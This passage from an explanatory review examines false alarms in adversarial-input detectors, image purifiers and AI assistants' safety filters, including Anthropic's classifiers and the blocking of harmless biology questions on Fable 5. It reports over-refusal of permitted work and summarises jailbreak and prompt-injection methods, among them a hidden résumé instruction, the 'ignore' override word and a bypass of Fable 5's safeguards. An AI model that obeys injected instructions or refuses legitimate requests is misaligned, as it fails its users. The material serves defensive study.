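The effect of a false alarm on a patient depends on how the hospital uses the classifier. A hospital that takes 500 chest X-rays a day and uses a detector with an FPR of 3.0% would get about 15 false alarms a day. If a radiologist reads every X-ray promptly, an alarm may add a few minutes. If the classifier decides which X-rays to read first, an alarm could remove an urgent case from the front of the queue and delay treatment. A detector that flagged a fifth of scans, as the MRI figures above suggest, would produce 100 false alarms a day at this hospital, and staff might start to ignore them.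 These effects are plausible, but none of the studies measured delays or harm to patients.

### Simulated and real particle collisions

Particle physicists rarely have to worry about attackers, but they do worry about simulation errors. They usually train classifiers on simulated collisions, because they know what happened in them, and then apply the classifiers to real collisions. If the simulation is slightly wrong, the classifier may learn to rely on the error.

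Physicists check for this by comparing simulated and real data, one measurement or pair of measurements at a time. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) ask what these checks could miss. Their method, CONSERVAttack, alters simulated collisions so that a classifier mislabels them, while keeping the distribution of each measurement and the correlations between measurements almost unchanged. It changed the classifier's answer for 89% of collisions in one task and about 68% in another.

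They then trained a detector only on simulated data to separate altered collisions from clean ones, and ran it on real collisions recorded in 2012 by the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. No one had tampered with the real collisions, so every alarm on them was false.

The detector passed nearly the same share of real collisions as of clean simulated ones. At strict settings, where it passed a collision only if it rated it more than 80% likely to be clean, the share was around 80% for both. Moving from simulated to real data therefore caused few extra false alarms, unlike moving from photographs to satellite images with GeoLID. But the FPR on simulated data was already about 20% at those settings. Results for real collisions also varied more between the ten versions of the detector that Bechtle and colleagues trained, so the averages may match closely even if the results for a given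 version do not.

Some of the false alarms were not random. If each of ten detectors independently flagged 5% of clean collisions (an invented figure), about 7.5% of collisions would get exactly two alarms, 1% would get three and 0.1% would get four. Bechtle and colleagues made the same calculation with the detectors' actual error rate on simulated data. They found significantly more collisions with two, three or four alarms than independent errors would produce. Several detectors evidently misclassified the same clean collisions as altered, so training the detector again would not reliably clear them. A majority vote among the ten might clear them, since four alarms out of ten are still a minority.

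For physicists, the direct effect of a false alarm is lost data. Discarding 20% of collisions at random would increase the relative statistical uncertainty of a simple count by about 12% (1/√0.8 ≈ 1.12). Losing different shares of real and simulated collisions could do more damage, because collecting more data would not remove the resulting error. If the detector passed 80% of simulated collisions but only 78% of real ones, and physicists used the simulation to correct for the loss, they would underestimate the number of real collisions by 2.5%. The 12% and 2.5% figures are calculated from assumed losses, as the study did not measure the detector's effect on a physics result.

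## What do purifiers do to harmless images?

Purifiers can remove or invent detail in harmless images, and can make a model give wrong answers on images it would otherwise have got right. These errors don't count as false alarms, because a purifier doesn't raise alarms. Purification typically lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by a few percentage points, but the loss can exceed 35 points when a model has to read small text.

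The closest equivalent of the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the model gets right before purification and wrong after it, or the damage rate for short. Studies usually report only the model's accuracy before and after. That can hide much of the damage, because purification also turns some wrong answers into right ones. Suppose a purifier processes 1,000 harmless images (the figures are invented):

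| | Right after purification | Wrong after purification |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 850 | 50 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 70 |

If purification lowers accuracy on 1,000 harmless images from 90% to 88%, the net loss is 20 correct answers. In this example, 50 correct answers became wrong, a damage rate of 5% of all images, and 30 wrong answers became correct. If another 20 images went from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer, purification changed 100 answers in all.

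The damage rate equals the drop in accuracy plus the share of images that purification repaired. It is therefore at least the drop in accuracy and at most the share of images the model gets wrong after purification. In this example, the two accuracy figures limit it to between 2% and 12%.

### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known purifier, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove random noise from images and can generate new ones by starting from pure noise. DiffPure works in three steps:

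1. It adds random noise to the image x, up to a chosen time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost nothing but noise).
2. It runs the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, removing a little of the noise at each step.
3. It passes the result to the classifier.

The formula for the noisy image is

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. As t* rises, α falls from 1 towards 0, so the picture fades while the noise grows. With the noise schedule that most such models use, t* = 0.1 fades the picture by about 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels out of 255. An attack with the common budget of 8/255 shifts each pixel by at most 8 levels, so the noise largely drowns it out.

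The noise also hides a faint scratch or a fine texture that differs from its surroundings by 8 levels. The diffusion model then fills in the missing detail with something plausible, based on its training images. At t* = 0.15, the noise rises to about 59 levels, which hides more of both the attack and the picture.

Nie and colleagues prove both halves of this trade-off. As noise increases, the attacked images as a group become harder to tell from clean ones. But the guaranteed limit on how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the original x gets looser:

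‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here a is the attack, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The limit holds with high probability. For a harmless image, a is zero, but the other two terms remain unless t* is also zero. They set an upper limit on the damage, and the actual damage may be smaller. *NADD* (2026) calls it a "purification error" when the purified image ends up in a different class from the original.

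### The cost in accuracy

In the original CIFAR-10 tests of DiffPure, a classifier correctly labeled 91.03% of clean images after purification at t* = 0.075 and 89.02% at t* = 0.1. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) reports 94.78% for a classifier of the same design without purification. The higher t* raised accuracy under one kind of attack from 77.43% to 81.40%.

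The best t* depended on the attack. For three other attacks it was 0.075, 0.1 and 0.15, while clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect may choose a high t* to be safe, which lowers accuracy on harmless images.

Nie and colleagues also tested how well a classifier detects glasses on faces after purification. With DiffPure at t* = 0.4, it classified 93.87% of clean faces correctly. With another purifier, which stopped none of the attacks, it classified 99.43% correctly. The gap suggests that DiffPure lowered accuracy on clean faces by at least five points, even though people can easily see glasses.

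Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, measured the trade-off in finer steps. They varied how many of the diffusion model's usual 1,000 noising steps DiffPure applied to CIFAR-10 images:

| Noising steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 110 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 130 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 140 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

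The percentages are consistent with a sample of 512 images. If that is the sample size, the extra 50 steps reduced the number of correct answers on clean images by a net 23 and increased it on attacked images by about 35. The last ten steps lost about eight correct answers and gained only about three.

Clean accuracy also depends on how the purifier removes the noise. The original method adds a little fresh noise at every backward step and needs many steps. Its clean accuracy was 90.49% with 100 backward steps, 68.75% with five, and 17.58% with one, which is not much better than guessing among ten classes. A method that adds no fresh noise still reached 91.80% with a single step. An operator who shortens the original process to save time could therefore cause most harmless images to be misclassified.

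Li and colleagues' own purifier, ADBM, retrains the diffusion model to turn attacked images back into their clean originals. A larger classifier got 97.02% of clean images right without a purifier, 92.5% after DiffPure and 91.9% after ADBM. By the limits above, DiffPure's damage rate was between about 4.5% and 7.5%. Average accuracy under three kinds of attack was 49.1% with DiffPure and 53.5% with ADBM. The 0.6-point difference between them on clean images is within the margin of error.

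They also found that earlier tests had overstated the protection. When they repeated one of the original experiments with a more thorough attack, accuracy fell from 71.29% to 45.83%. The loss of accuracy on harmless images stayed the same, so users were getting much less security in return for it than the earlier tests had suggested.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports the same trade-off. Raising the purifier's main setting from 2 to 3 cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.18% to 85.68% but raised accuracy under attack from 48.17% to 69.08%.

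### Detail that accuracy doesn't measure

Chen and Lu compared clean ImageNet photographs before and after purification. One of their measures, PSNR, can be converted into a typical error per pixel. The table lists this error alongside their accuracy figures for a classifier that gets 80.85% of photographs right without purification.

| Purifier | Typical pixel error (of 255 levels) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
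|---|---|---|---|
| MAEP | about 5 | 77.97% | 73.94% |
| DDA | about 14 | 77.92% | 1.37% |
| DiffPure | about 14 | 70.01% | 67.11% |

MAEP, Chen and Lu's own purifier, doesn't use diffusion. DDA uses diffusion, but its designers built it to repair corrupted photographs, and it stops almost no attacks. MAEP and DDA have nearly the same clean accuracy, although DDA changes the pixels about three times as much. In the published examples, DiffPure visibly alters the texture of a kiwi, a strawberry and some bread. Its typical pixel error is also larger than the biggest change an 8/255 attack may make.

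Chen and Lu copied DiffPure's accuracy figures from other papers, which may have used a different version of their classifier. Their version came from the software library PyTorch, which also offers an older one that classifies about 76% of photographs correctly. If the copied results came from the older version, DiffPure lowered accuracy by about 6 points instead of 11.

Losing detail should reduce accuracy more when the classes are harder to tell apart, and some results fit this. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, DiffPure lowered clean accuracy from 94.78% to between 88% and 90%. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but a hundred classes, it lowered clean accuracy from 81.66% to 61.98%, so at least 19 in every 100 harmless images went from being classified correctly to being misclassified.

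When the same study used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 instead, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 81.00%, almost the same as without purification. The finer classes therefore can't be the whole explanation. The diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 may have been poor, or the settings may have differed. The transferred purifier also protected less, with 40.00% accuracy under attack compared with 61.19%.

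### Removing an attack that isn't there

Some purifiers learn from pairs of attacked and clean images. Training adjusts them so that their output matches the clean original. DISCO, an earlier purifier that Chen and Lu tested, works this way, and MAEP does so in part.

Such a purifier learns to subtract a typical attack. It may also subtract one from a harmless image, pushing the image too far in the opposite direction. Chen and Lu simulated this by subtracting attack patterns from clean CIFAR-10 training images. A classifier labeled 89.94% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 95.16% of attacked images restored by the same subtraction.

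With actual purifiers, the classifier was also less accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images than on attacked ones. With DISCO, it was right on 69.78% of clean images and 76.91% of attacked ones. With MAEP, the figures were 73.67% and 76.22%.

Attackers in these tests didn't know about the purifier, so the results for attacked images are probably better than they would be against attackers who did. An attack pattern also depends on the image's correct label, which may give the purifier information that a harmless image lacks.

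### JPEG and smoothing

The simplest purifiers re-save the image as a JPEG, smooth it or reduce its number of colours. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that JPEG and two smoothing filters leave clean images nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers alter them in stronger, more structured ways. It also finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often smooth an attack into something less harmful.

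Small changes to an image can still make a classifier mislabel it. The median filter that Xu and colleagues used for detection lowered clean accuracy by more than five points on CIFAR-10. JPEG compression gives limited protection. Even against the faintest attack Dziugaite and colleagues tried, it brought the classifier's accuracy back to only 48%, compared with 58% on the original photographs.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared simple and diffusion purifiers on the same images in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They showed an AI model screenshots of a made-up web shop, each with five products, and asked it to choose a particular one. It chose correctly on 93% of 200 clean pages. In the attacks, a visible disturbance on a wrong product's photo steered the model towards that product. The attackers didn't know about the purifier.

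| Purifier | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Accuracy on attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 1.0 | 28.3% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% |
| 16 levels per colour channel | −0.5 | 26.7% |
| 4 levels per colour channel | 10.0 | 35.0% |
| Diffusion, t* = 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| Diffusion, t* = 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| Diffusion, t* = 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

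At t* = 0.2, diffusion lowered accuracy on clean pages about as much as moderate JPEG compression did, but it gave more protection, more than doubling accuracy on attacked pages. Raising t* to 0.4 lowered clean accuracy by another 11.5 points and brought no benefit. With 200 pages, each page counts for half a point, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The −0.5 in the fourth row means that accuracy rose slightly, but some answers could still have changed from right to wrong if more changed the other way.

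### Screenshots and small text

Most diffusion models work at a fixed size, often 256 by 256 pixels, so many purifiers shrink the image first. Shrinking a screenshot from 960 to 256 pixels wide leaves a 10-pixel-wide letter less than 3 pixels wide.

Lin and colleagues measured this effect with TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They used Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the areas where the model's attention is highest. Accuracy fell by 35.7 points when they shrank the photographs before purifying them, and by 4.0 points when they instead cut each full-size photograph into overlapping tiles. On 1,000 further questions, the losses were 41.5 and 5.9 points.

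The 4.0 figure comes from purifying each photograph 20 times and taking the most common answer. Because the process is random, each run can damage different details. With a single run, the average loss was 10.8 points. Each run takes 1.41 seconds, so 20 runs take about 28 seconds per photograph.

Full-size tiles worked less well with a second, older AI model. Shrinking lowered its score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than tiling did, so tiling must have lowered it by about 26.5. Two gentler purifiers, SSNI and DiffCAP, lowered the same model's score by only 2.1 and 0.1 points, but they protected it much less than DC did on the web-shop pages.

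Neither test fully shows whether small text in screenshots stays readable. The web-shop pages are screenshots, but the model chose products by their photos. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the correct photo, accuracy fell to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. TextVQA tests reading, but in photographs. A screenshot of a bank statement or spreadsheet may have much smaller text, and one altered digit could change the answer.

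### Distorted photographs, scans and satellite images

A diffusion purifier makes every image more like the images it learned from. This removes attacks, but it also changes harmless images that are unusual. Chen and Lu point out that developers often train classifiers on rotated and recoloured images, so the classifiers learn to ignore such changes. Developers usually don't train diffusion models this way, because the models would then generate unnatural pictures. A purifier may therefore make an odd colour more typical even when the classifier would have handled the original well.

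Chen and Lu gave ImageNet photographs the colours of 20 other pictures. The recolouring lowered accuracy about twice as much with diffusion purifiers as with MAEP. Nie and colleagues had already named sensitivity to colour and slowness as DiffPure's two main limitations.

Chen and Lu also tested photographs with common corruptions, and the diffusion purifiers again did worse. But that comparison measured accuracy on images that were both corrupted and attacked, so it is only indirect evidence about harmless ones. Purification might even help with some distortions, such as grain, because a diffusion model is built to remove noise and could correct more misclassifications than it causes. It looks less promising for blur and heavy compression, which remove detail that the model can only guess at.

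None of these studies tested tissue slides, medical scans or satellite images, though there are reasons to expect more damage on all three. Pathologists stain tissue so that colour shows its structure, and colour is a known weakness of diffusion purifiers. Purification could smooth away a small sign of disease or replace it with healthy-looking tissue. A purifier trained on photographs might also redraw small buildings in a satellite image, and one made for three colour channels can't process extra spectral bands without changes.

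A hospital could limit the harm by giving the purified copy only to the model and keeping the original for the radiologist. To measure the damage, it could run the classifier on the same harmless scans with and without purification and count how many correct answers become wrong.

### Purify everything, or only what a detector flags?

A system that purifies every input doesn't refuse anyone or treat anyone as an attacker. It needs no threshold and has no detector for an attacker to evade. But if purification changes a user's answer from right to wrong, the user probably won't find out, whereas a harmless user blocked by a filter at least knows that something went wrong.

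Purifying only flagged images spares most harmless ones. Suppose a purifier damages 5% of harmless images and restores the right answer on 80% of adversarial ones. Combining it with the invented detector described at the start, which had three possible thresholds, gives:

| Images purified | Harmless images damaged | Adversarial images restored |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 80% |
| Flagged at the low threshold | 1% | 76% |
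| Flagged at the middle threshold | 0.25% | 68% |
| Flagged at the high threshold | 0.05% | 48% |

The low threshold looks attractive here. It flags 20% of harmless images, which would be too many if the system blocked them, but purification damages only one in twenty of the flagged images. Purifying only the flagged images also saves time, since one run of DC on a web-shop page took about a second in a shortened version and 46 seconds in the original.

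The calculation assumes that flagged harmless images are no more fragile than others. They are probably more fragile, since many detectors flag images whose label changes easily. If the purifier damaged 20% of the flagged harmless images instead of 5%, 4% of all harmless images would be damaged at the low threshold, and purifying only flagged images would prevent little damage.

Lin and colleagues tested a related idea, SSNI, which estimates how much noise each image needs and so could in principle add less to harmless ones. But its estimates for the disturbed product photos were only about 1% higher than for clean ones. A fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount gave 75.0% accuracy on attacked pages, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. These attacks were smooth and visible. SSNI was designed for fainter ones, so it might do better against those.

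Purifying only part of an image didn't help either. On the web-shop pages, purifying just the product photos lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else lowered it by 0.8 points. The purifier damaged the details the model needed, which were also the ones the attacker had altered.

Selective purification also depends on the detector's false-positive rate in practice. An early version of the median-filter detector by Kim and colleagues could barely tell attacked images from compressed real photographs. To catch most attacks, a system that relied on it would probably have to purify most compressed photographs too, even though they have already lost some detail to compression.

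## What do false alarms cost users of AI assistants?

After a false alarm, an AI assistant may refuse a harmless request or pass it to a weaker model, so the user usually gets no answer or a worse one. In published tests, filters flag anywhere from 0% to 100% of harmless inputs, largely because the filters are designed to detect different things and the tests use different kinds of harmless input.

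Most of the published figures from systems in use come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Comparable figures from other AI companies are hard to find.

### What happens after an alarm

| Response to an alarm | Effect on a harmless user |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets no answer |
| Switch to a weaker model | Gets an answer that may be worse |
| Pause | Has to edit the message or choose another model |
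| Extra instructions to the model | May get a more guarded answer without knowing why |
| Check by a stronger filter | Usually notices nothing |
| Human review | May have a private conversation read by a stranger |

If a filter suspects that a user is trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add text to the model's standing instructions to steer its reply.

When a filter flags a biology or cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable Claude model normally answers it and the user sees a notice about the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back can set off the filter again, because the flagged message is still part of the conversation. If the user turns off automatic switching,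 a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

The filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories. A user can therefore trigger an alarm with text that somebody else wrote.

Some users also pay for the blocked request. If the biology filter stops a request before Fable 5 begins to answer, Anthropic still charges for it, and separately for the weaker model's answer. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and applies it where it considers false alarms rarest.

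Fable 5 launched with one set of hidden safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised, made them visible and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its filters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it had hidden them because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms.

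Making a safeguard visible may therefore cause more false alarms, at least for a while. But a user who knows about the switch can rephrase the request, complain or use another tool. With a hidden safeguard, as with a purifier, a harmless user may get a worse answer and never find out why.

### Altered pixels or suspicious meaning?

If someone sends an assistant a sharp photograph of a medicine bottle and asks how many tablets would be dangerous, a filter based on meaning may flag the question, but little in the image would trigger a detector of altered pixels. If the photograph is badly compressed and the person asks what the label says, the pixel detector is more likely than the meaning filter to raise a false alarm. The false-positive rate of one kind of filter is therefore almost no help in estimating the other's.

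Both kinds protect vision-language models, which take images and text together, from jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to do something its safety training should prevent. The attacker may alter an image's pixels, write the harmful request inside a picture, or disguise it in a story or an unusual format.

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, present a detector of altered pixels. Part of it splits an image into frequencies and averages two numbers. One is the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy. The other describes how evenly the image's content is spread across the frequencies:

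H = Σ q · log q

where q is each frequency's share of the total. Blur and JPEG compression also change the balance of frequencies, so both are likely to shift the score of a harmless photograph.

It is hard to predict whether blurring a photograph would make it look more suspicious, because the effects on the two halves of the score partly cancel out. Blurring concentrates the image in the low frequencies, which lowers the ratio but raises H. Zhong and colleagues state that H moves closer to zero when the frequencies are more evenly spread, but their formula does the opposite. Four equally strong frequencies give −1.39, while one frequency with 97% of the total and three with 1% each give −0.17.

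The other part of DE-FIVE hides random patches of the image and records how the model's internal description of it changes. If the change resembles the average change for a few known attacks (between 4 and 32 in one experiment), this part treats the image as suspicious. Comparing images with known attacks could make it less sensitive to compression, depending on which attacks the operator supplies as examples.

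Detectors built to catch altered pixels can fail badly on attacks that work through meaning. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested MirrorCheck, which compares a model's descriptions of an image before and after a clean-up step. On the model LLaVA, its AUROC was 0.93 against one attack that alters pixels, but only 0.44 to 0.51 against three that manipulate the prompt. It scored only 0.37 against a second pixel attack, and on another model, Qwen2.5-VL, its score against the first fell to 0.36. When the AUROC is below 0.5, an operator who lowered the threshold to catch the attacks would tend to flag a larger share of harmless inputs than of attacks.

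Liang and colleagues' own detector had AUROCs of at least 0.9997 on the same attacks. It learns what safe inputs look like and flags inputs that differ from them. Its safe training examples are questions about objects in pictures, such as whether a vehicle is tall and large, and its unsafe ones are requests for help with things like hacking into government databases. A nurse's question about an overdose resembles neither, so a detector of this kind may well flag it if the training data included no such questions labelled as safe.

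### Mismatched pictures and alarming words

Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, tested directly for false alarms of this kind. Their filter learns from harmless pairs of images and text, and from imitation attacks that they make by altering those pairs in three ways:

1. They break the match between image and text, for example by attaching a question that belongs to another picture or covering part of the image.
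2. They insert a description of something harmful into the question and a small cue, such as a word, into the image.
3. They wrap the question in a template of the sort that attackers use to disguise a request.

The filter gives each new input a score for each kind of change and raises an alarm when their weighted sum passes a threshold.

Some of these imitation attacks are things harmless people do. A user may send a photograph of a dog and then ask for a soup recipe, or cover part of a picture with a thumb. A pharmacist's question may contain the kind of phrase that the researchers insert to make a harmless question count as harmful.

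Jing and colleagues tested the filter on three sets of 218 harmless inputs each. It flagged eight inputs (3.67%) in the set where the image and text did not match, and 40 (18.35%) in the set with safety-sensitive wording. Other methods flagged between 44.5% and 81.7% of the safety-sensitive inputs.

SelfGuard is clearly better than its rivals here, since even with only 218 inputs its true false alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 24%. The observed rate of nearly one in five is still high for someone whose work involves such wording. But the researchers chose these inputs because they are difficult, so the rate for an ordinary mixture of requests should be much lower. Neither figure measures how often the filter would flag a compressed photograph.

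*VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a filter that also reads text and image together and blocks whatever it flags. Depending on the test, the filter classified between 96.33% and 100% of harmless inputs correctly, so it wrongly blocked at most 3.67%. The harmless inputs in the two comparisons may differ greatly, so these results don't show that the filter is five times as good as SelfGuard on sensitive wording.

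VLMShield's training data also give some reason for caution. Its 22,000 harmless examples came from two collections of captioned images, and its 22,400 malicious ones were jailbreak attempts. A filter could do well on such data by recognising requests that look like captioning tasks. Qi and colleagues compared several datasets to check for this and concluded that their filter responds to the meaning of an attack. Harmless questions from doctors or security staff would be a harder test.

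### Typos, code and the word "ignore"

Text filters can also judge form or meaning. A perplexity filter judges form, which makes it the closest textual equivalent of a pixel detector. It uses a language model to measure how predictable a piece of text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and p is the probability that the language model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. Fluent text has low perplexity. Some automated attacks add a string of apparent gibberish that causes a model to answer. Gibberish has high perplexity, so the filter raises an alarm when perplexity exceeds some threshold.

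Short, hastily typed messages are the most exposed to false alarms from perplexity-based detectors, because a typo raises the perplexity of a short message more than that of a long one. For example, suppose a four-token message has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25 (all invented), which give a perplexity of about 3.2. If a typo splits the second word into two unlikely tokens, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 18. In a 100-token message with the same starting perplexity, the same typo would raise it only to about 3.4.

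Other harmless text can be unpredictable. A pasted error log may contain serial numbers and file names that no model could predict, and computer code can include long random keys. A language model trained on little text in a rare language will assign low probability to ordinary sentences in it. A threshold set on polished English could flag all of these, but it would miss a fluent, politely worded jailbreak.

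In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an assistant will read for someone else. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a job applicant whose résumé photograph contains a hidden order to recommend an interview. Attackers who write injections as text often tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, so a filter against prompt injection may learn to react to words such as "ignore". It could then flag a teacher's request to ignore the spelling mistakes and mark the argument.

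The NotInject test set consists of harmless prompts that contain words that can trigger a filter. Because every prompt is a hard case, a filter's false-positive rate on NotInject should be higher than in everyday use. The test is better suited to showing whether a filter depends on individual words than to estimating that everyday rate.

### Refusals in ordinary Claude conversations

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters designed to identify, based on their meaning, requests and answers that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow, such as college chemistry homework.

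According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, someone who sends 20 harmless queries a day on typical topics would be wrongly refused about once every 100 days, compared with about once every 13 days at the earlier rate.

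Most of the improvement probably comes from how the new system handles an alarm:

1. A cheap probe reads the model's internal activations during every exchange.
2. If it finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a stronger filter that reads the question and the answer together.
3. Only the second stage can cause a refusal.

In a hypothetical example, a probe that flags 5% of a million harmless exchanges sends 50,000 of them to the second stage. If that stage wrongly confirms 1% of those, 500 exchanges end in a refusal, or 0.05% of the original million. The probe can therefore have a high false-positive rate with few users noticing. It has to be sensitive, because the second stage can't catch an attack that the probe misses.

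Red-teamers, people hired or invited to attack the system, found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, so the low refusal rate does not seem to come from a lenient filter. It does depend on the filter covering a narrow subject, weapons of mass destruction, which few everyday conversations come close to.

### How often did Claude Fable 5 switch models?

Fable 5's filters have a much broader scope. At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic reported that they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also said it had set them cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

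The 5% counts sessions instead of requests and includes correct alarms, so it is not a false-positive rate. If each session had 20 requests, an independent 0.26% chance of a switch on each request would be enough to produce at least one switch in 5% of sessions. The 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 counts only refusals of harmless queries, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that Fable 5's filters were a hundred times worse.

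The same average false alarm rate can affect users very differently. If 1,000 people have 20 sessions each and false alarms interrupt 5% of sessions, 1,000 sessions are interrupted. That could be one session for each person, or all 20 sessions for 50 people, who could then hardly use the model.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated test, suggests that the second picture is more accurate. It gave Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects, and counted how many the filters blocked.

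| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the questions were evidently not the problem.

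The overall rate was 43 in 120, or 36%, but it would have been lower with more mathematics and less biology. The test is also weak evidence that the filters block school biology more often than virology, because if they blocked both at the same rate, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one test in ten. The questions were the first 15 in each subject, not a random selection.

The contrast between biology and mathematics is much too large to be chance. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, rather than delay the release by weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

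In August it retrained the filter with more detailed rules about what to allow, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. The reduction does not show what share of the remaining switches are false alarms. The 15-out-of-15 result predates this change, so it may not describe the model since then.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 causes fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its filters are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also has biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

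### How much worse is the weaker model?

Switching to a weaker model does the user little harm if that model can do the job just as well. Benchmarks give a rough idea of the difference between the two models, because their tasks are harmless and have known answers.

In a post on a software vendor's blog, Kelly compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of tasks and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8%. The stricter safeguards seem to have prevented the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could.

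*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results for the original Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of AI systems that carry out tasks. The model passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the filters diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, and if that is a plain average over all tasks, the filters diverted roughly 15% of them. The gap of about five points may overstate or understate the effect of switching models, since the diverted tasks could have been harder or easier than the rest.

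The same article reports a much larger drop on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, where Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. If the whole drop came from counting blocked questions as wrong, the filters blocked about 40% of the questions the model would have got right. In the Claude app, the weaker model would normally answer a blocked question, so users would see a smaller fall in quality.

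Programs that use Claude through its programming interface get an automatic switch only if the developer has set it up. Otherwise, a flagged request returns a reason for stopping but no answer. In the unsigned test, each block appeared as an error, and according to the test's write-up, one such error could halt a larger job shared between several AI agents. Somebody may lose a day if a job stops overnight, which is more serious than missing the answer to a quiz question.

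### When the company means to block harmless requests

Some of these alarms are false only from the user's point of view. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the Fable 5 filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
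| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow |

Dual-use requests can help both attackers and defenders. For example, a penetration tester breaks into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Anthropic accepts that this work is legitimate, but it deliberately blocks such requests because its filters cannot verify who is asking or whether the client has agreed. The tester therefore experiences an over-refusal even though the filter worked as intended.

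This repeats the earlier dispute about images that a model gets wrong. A false-positive rate that covers only requests in the benign row will be lower than one that covers every well-intentioned request, so readers need to know which rate a company uses.

Some blocks in the benign row are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but close enough to dangerous ones that the filters block them too. A wider margin makes it harder to slip a harmful request through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

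The margin can also grow after an incident. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could do the same things, and concluded that the method exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

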